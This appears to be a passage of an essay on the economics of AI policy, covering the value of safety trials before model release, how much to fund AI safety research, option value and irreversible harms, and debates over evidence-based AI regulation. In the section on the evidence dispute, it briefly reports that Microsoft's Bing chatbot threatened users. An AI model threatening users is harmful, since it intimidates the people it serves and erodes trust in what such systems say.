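A developer wants to release a model that might help beginners make biological weapons. The government can allow the release now or delay it for six months while the developer adds a safeguard that removes the danger. The delay would cost society $2 billion. The model has a 3% chance of giving beginners real help, in which case releasing it now would cause $40 billion of harm on average.

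Without a trial, the government should allow the release, because the expected harm is $1.2 billion and the delay costs $2 billion. A laboratory trial would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If the trial flagged the model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise from 3% to about 20% and the expected harm would rise to about $8 billion, so the government should delay the release.

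| Outcome | Probability | Gain from running the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model, trial flags it | 2.4% | $38 billion |
| Dangerous model, trial misses it | 0.6% | None |
| Safe model, trial flags it | 9.7% | −$2 billion |
| Safe model, trial clears it | 87.3% | None |

The trial is worth about $720 million on average, before subtracting its cost. If it cost $20 million, it would be an excellent use of public money.

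Its value depends heavily on what the government can do with the result:

- If the government has no power to delay the release and the developer would ignore the result, the trial is worth nothing for this decision.
- If the result arrives after half the harm has already happened, the trial is worth only about $240 million. The harm it can prevent falls by half, but a false alarm still costs $2 billion.
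- If the developer has already published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, so the result comes too late to change the release.

As with the earlier product study, people who disagree about the risk can still agree that the trial is worth running. A $20 million trial is justified if the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 0.7% and 19%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% would delay the release if there were no trial, but would allow it after a reassuring result.

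A government can make measurement more useful by deciding in advance how it will respond to the results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when AI systems that automate AI research would pose severe risks. If a system crossed one, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Fist and colleagues are not sure that slowing AI development would do more good than harm, but a threshold could at least allow a test result to trigger a decision.

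How much spending on measurement is justified depends on how many such decisions there are. If ten models a year each raised three questions, and each question needed a $20 million trial, the total would be $600 million a year. That is a lot more than governments now spend on testing AI, but far less than $300 billion, which is about 1% of US GDP. Many tests would cost much less than $20 million, and a regulator could require developers to pay for some of them.

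### How much should anyone trust these numbers?

The probability of a disaster is a guess in every one of these calculations. In Jones's survey, changing the wording of the question doubled the median answer. Averaging over 10 million simulations doesn't solve this, because Jones also had to choose the ranges they draw from. A government has to pick one budget without knowing which simulation is closest to the truth, and averaging the best budget from each simulation may not give the best choice.

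A rough guess at the risk can be enough to justify the $20 million trial, which makes sense across a wide range of probabilities. The best share of GDP to spend depends much more on the estimate, rising in the corrected model from zero at a 1% probability to 8.3% at 5%. Greater uncertainty about the risk strengthens the case for starting with studies that would reduce it.

The amount of risk a dollar removes is even harder to estimate. Jones assumes that spending a full year of GDP would remove half of the removable risk, but nobody has spent close to that much on AI safety. Funders could learn more from smaller projects, such as testing a safeguard on several models and measuring how often attacks succeed before and after adding it. These tests could show which safeguards deserve more funding, though they would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

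*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a post on a forum about charitable giving, estimates that global spending on AI safety in 2024 was just over $100 million. It uses Jones's results to argue that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times that amount. This argument treats all the spending in Jones's model as AI safety spending of the kind that already exists, and it relies on results that may understate the cost tenfold.

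A commenter on the post objects that charities can save a life in poor countries for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less than the $10 million per life in Jones's model. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was using the values American policymakers already use. That is a fair defence of the figure, but a government also has to compare AI safety with other ways of protecting its own citizens. If $10 billion spent on detecting pandemics early would save more lives, breaking even would not be enough to justify the AI programme.

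### How fast the field could use more money

The field may not have enough skilled people to spend a much larger budget well. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including computing, $10 billion over five years would pay for about 6,700 researchers. Spending 1% of US GDP a year would pay for about a million, and even very successful recruitment could not find that many qualified people within a few years.

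The UK's Alignment Project gives a rough idea of how much more money the field could use straight away. At its average grant, funding the 41 shortlisted applications it turned down would have cost another £18 million. If a quarter of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications were good enough, funding that quarter would have cost about £83 million. A larger or more permanent fund would attract more applicants, so the field may be able to use more than this in later years.

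Interest in working on AI safety seems high. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reports that more than 3,700 people applied for its policy fellowships. But policy work requires different skills from technical research, and the number of applicants does not show how many could do the work.

Raising budgets too quickly can push up salaries instead of producing more research. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a significant part of any increase in US government research spending went to higher pay for scientists and engineers. This could be a particular problem in AI safety, where public funders compete with developers for the same people. Higher pay might still be worthwhile if it persuaded researchers to leave work on making AI more powerful.

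A sudden increase in funding can also cause trouble later. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health between 1998 and 2003, and universities hired more researchers and built more laboratories. When the budget stopped growing, more scientists were competing for the same money, and the share of applications that won funding fell sharply.

Governments can spend money faster on computing than on hiring, and some researchers cannot study large models because they lack computing power. AI systems may also let each researcher do more. Fist and colleagues describe AI as already superhuman at many aspects of software development, which is a large part of many safety experiments. People would still have to choose the questions and check the results, and learning to do that well takes years.

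A government could increase its budget for AI safety research in steps and publish each year how good the best rejected applications were. If experts thought most of them deserved funding, it could increase the budget quickly. If quality fell sharply just below the cutoff, it would do better to pay for training and computing first.

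## Whether to regulate before the results are in

A government that funds a study of a product's safety still has to decide whether to restrict the product before the results are in. It can leave the product on sale and restrict it later if the study finds harm, or restrict it now and lift the restriction if the study finds none. The better choice depends largely on which mistake is easier to undo.

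### Keeping a choice open

Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose fishermen want to stock a lake with a foreign species. The new fish would be worth $100 million in each of the next two decades, but there is a 30% chance that it would also do $250 million of damage per decade. Biologists will know if the fish is harmful by the end of the first decade, whether or not anyone stocks the lake. Until then, the expected value of the fish is $25 million a decade.

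| | If people can remove the fish | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Stock the lake now | 25 + (0.7 × 100) = $95m | 25 + 25 = $50m |
| Ban the fish until the results are in | 0.7 × 100 = $70m | 0.7 × 100 = $70m |

If removing the fish would end the damage, it is better to stock the lake now and wait for the results. If nobody can remove the fish, a temporary ban is better by $20 million, even though stocking the lake would do more good than harm on average. The ban gives up $25 million in the first decade, but it lets the government decide after it has the results. The choice is worth $70 million with the results and $25 million without them, so the option value is $45 million.

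The ban is the better choice if the chance of damage is above 25% for a fish that nobody can remove, or above 40% for a fish that people can remove. So here too, people don't have to agree on an exact prior.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) sets out the argument for cases where the harm is permanent, and concludes that an efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction of the activity". The restriction is worthwhile only if the answer comes in time to be useful. If the biologists had only an even chance of finishing in the first decade, banning the permanent fish would be worth $47.5 million, slightly less than stocking the lake at once.

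### Rules that are hard to undo

Regulation can also be irreversible. A power company that installs filters on its chimneys cannot get the money back if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) weighs such sunk costs against permanent environmental damage.

In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and prevents the emission of 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant that builds up in the environment. Each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it lasts. In ten years the government will learn that the true figure is either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, because the benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then acting only if the figure is $30, is worth $87 million more, because there is an even chance that the government will never have to spend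 the $2 billion.

In Pindyck's main example, 2% of the pollutant breaks down each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it. By his formula, the government would have to recover at least about 75% for acting now to be better.

Greater uncertainty about the damage favours waiting in this model, even if the average stays the same. If the figure were either $0 or $40, waiting would be better by $506 million. The wider range matters mainly because the government would have more reason to regret the $2 billion if the pollutant proved harmless. If the damage were high, it would adopt the policy sooner or later anyway.

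Option value can therefore support either regulating now or waiting, depending as much on the kind of rule as on the kind of harm. A rule that makes companies rebuild their factories has a much larger sunk cost than one that makes them file a report.

### Learning from drugs already on sale

The biologists in the lake example could learn just as much without the fish. But doctors may discover a rare risk of a new medicine only after many people have taken it. A side effect that kills one patient in 10,000 has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000.

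Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the FDA avoids uncertain risks too strongly and so learns too little. They imagine a patient who needs treatment twice. The old treatment works half the time. The new one also has an estimated 50% chance of working, but its true success rate could be anything from zero to 100%. If the patient tries the new treatment first and it works, the estimate rises to 67% and he stays with it. If it fails, he switches to the old one. He can expect about 1.08 successes this way, compared with 1 from taking the old treatment twice. If doctors had already seen the new treatment work in 100 out of 200 patients, he would gain almost nothing by trying it.

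Viscusi and Zeckhauser think regulators fear blame. A drug that kills people causes a scandal, whereas it is hard to identify the patients who died because a drug was unavailable. They cite an experiment in which 91 American judges chose between two hypothetical drugs. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate of the new one's risk was one in 150,000, but some scientists thought the risk could be as high as one in 50,000. Most judges (57%) chose the old drug, mainly because they thought it carried less risk of a lawsuit.

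The evidence about the FDA itself is weaker. Viscusi and Zeckhauser concede that its bias towards caution is "not well documented", and they report that it roughly halved its review times between 1993 and 2003. Early approval helps later patients only if someone collects the results and acts on them. Of 548 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received the FDA's strongest warning and 16 left the market. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser say the agency is reluctant to withdraw a drug because that means admitting a mistake.

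### When research takes the place of a decision

A call for more research can be a way to avoid acting, as critics of George W. Bush's climate policy argued. In March 2001, two months after he took office, Bush dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. In a letter to four senators he cited the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge", the lack of affordable ways to capture the gas, and the risk of higher electricity prices. In June he announced a new research programme.

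Bush had a reasonable defence. He said the United States had spent more on climate research since 1990 than Japan and the 15 countries of the European Union combined. He rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the main climate treaty at the time, because it set no limits for China or India. The Senate had voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining a treaty of that kind. Power plants last for decades, so forcing companies to replace them early would have wasted much of the money already spent on them, and better technology might have made the same emissions cuts cheaper later. In 2002 he set a target of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18% in ten years, mostly through voluntary measures. He promised a review in 2012, with further action if the country was off track and "sound science" justified it.

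But he did not say what finding would be enough, and the review was due more than three years after he would have to leave office. If the economy grew by 3% a year, the target would have let total emissions rise by about 10%, and later cuts would not remove the extra carbon dioxide. The administration was also late with the research. The National Climate Assessment due in 2004 came out in 2008, after a court ordered the government to produce it.

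In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles, partly because of scientific uncertainty. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that uncertainty justified this only if it was too great for the agency to judge whether the gases contributed to climate change. Other regulators that want to wait for research should likewise have to explain why they cannot decide without it.

### The dispute over evidence and AI

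In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, mostly academics, argued in "A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy" that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If a search engine already gives criminals the same instructions as a chatbot, a rule against chatbots providing them might cost a lot without protecting anyone.

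Early rules can also go out of date. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

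Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating can stop governments from getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and there is no data on kinds of accidents that have never happened. Casper and colleagues add that five of the article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not list. This is a reason to check the article's arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

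"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" distinguishes between substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. The paper argues that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. It lists 15 measures, including registering models, assessing their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

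Several of the measures would make strategic ignorance harder. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because the documents could be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues would require developers to keep records and let courts compare one developer's records with another's. The duty to assess risks is especially important, because a rule that covered only known risks would discourage developers from looking for more, as with chemicals.

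The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Bommasani's group also called for a register of models, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in these. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and others asked how policy could help produce evidence faster. The two sides could still disagree about how much process rules cost. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but they don't estimate it. They also accept that the information collected could lead to stricter rules later, which gives companies a reason to oppose even a cheap reporting rule.

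Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their ability to regulate first and restrict AI later if they need to. Governments would require reports from developers, hire experts, fund testing bodies and help companies protect their models from theft. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
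- Nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to manage them.
- Such a powerful technology will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments will need years to prepare for that.

The last assumption explains why they don't want governments to wait. An agency cannot recruit and train a team of specialists during an emergency, so a government that puts off hiring may lose the chance to regulate well.

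Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to deregulation. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the proposal. Congress passes few laws, so it would have struggled to reverse the ban if that had proved a mistake.

They recognise that governments could use new powers too early or abuse them, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. Their claim that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation is less convincing because it does not show which programmes to fund. The break-even figures for a catastrophe have the same limitation.

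Preparing now and restricting later also fails if the harm is sudden and permanent. Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules, which a government adopts in advance but applies only when a particular event occurs. For example, a government could require extra security for any model that passes a test of hacking ability. This avoids most of the burden of regulation if no such model appears, but it works only if the test detects the danger before the harm occurs.

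### Whether slower adoption buys learning

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should take up a technology that might turn out to be harmful. The technology improves faster than the one it replaces, and any harm grows as it improves. If a disaster reveals the harm, some industries will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when

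*G* > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*

where *G* is its gain this year from switching, *μ* is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster at some point, *λ* is the yearly chance that the disaster happens if one is coming, *η* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back, and *L* is the long-run loss if it can't.

Suppose an industry produces $100 million a year with the old technology and would produce $110 million with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology would also do $130 million of damage a year, a net loss of $20 million. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and the discount rate is 5%. If the industry couldn't switch back, it would lose the old technology's production, worth $2.5 billion, and suffer net losses worth $1 billion, so *L* is $3.5 billion. If *μ* is 20%, *λ* is 10% and *η* is 50%, the expected loss from using the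 new technology this year is $35 million, which is more than the $10 million gain, so the industry should wait.

Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. After five years, *μ* has fallen from 20% to about 13%, while the gain from switching has grown. On these figures, the industry should switch after about five and a half years, or after about seven if the new technology improved by 4.5% a year. The paper's most surprising result is that when the possible damage is large, people should often adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because the damage from a mistake they cannot undo grows faster too.

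Acemoglu and Lensman find that the safest industries should adopt a new technology first and that adoption should usually speed up over time. Companies will adopt it too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage it causes. A tax that differs by industry could correct this. If such a tax isn't possible, a government can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

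All of this assumes that people learn about the harm as time passes, however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators instead learn about harms by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because problems come to light sooner. The case for faster adoption is even stronger if people can stop using AI that proves harmful.

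Limited use can be better than either a ban or full use. In the lake example, suppose that nobody can remove the fish and that biologists can learn about the damage only by watching it happen. They would learn nothing from a ban in the first decade, so waiting would be worth only the $25 million from stocking the lake in the second. Stocking the whole lake now is worth $50 million. Stocking a closed-off tenth of it first is worth $68 million, provided that the fish cannot escape and that biologists learn as much from the small area as they would from the whole lake.

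### Rules with a review built in

A government can also put a time limit on a restriction or an approval and use that time to learn. It is especially important what happens if nobody makes a decision by the deadline. If an approval expires unless the government renews it, the company has a reason to do the study, as it does when the seller bears the burden of proof. The company has much less reason to do it if the approval continues by default.

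Drug regulators use both approaches. The European Union can approve a promising drug before the evidence is complete, but the approval lasts only a year at a time and the company has to keep working on the missing studies. The FDA's accelerated approval also requires further trials, but the drug stays on sale until the agency removes it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births. In 2019 a follow-up trial showed that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that the FDA can require the follow-up trial to be under way before it approves a drug.

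Expiry dates can be postponed too. The EU approves pesticide ingredients for a limited period, and its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022. Regulators had not finished their assessment by then, so the EU extended the approval for a year.

A regulator can also update part of a rule without replacing all of it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which AI models a law covers, because the agency can change a definition faster than a legislature can pass a new law. The disadvantage is that this gives unelected officials more power.

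Rules that might change make it harder for companies to plan. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell 35% after it appeared that courts might extend manufacturers' liability. Companies that expect a rule to end may also put off buying the equipment they need to comply with it. As Pindyck points out, this delay makes the rule cheaper to reverse, but the rule also does less good while it lasts.

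A review date is of little use unless a study finishes before it. If a rule lasts five years and the research takes seven, the government will have to decide again with no new evidence. When it adopts the rule, it should therefore pay for the research or order a company to do it, and set the review for after the results are due.
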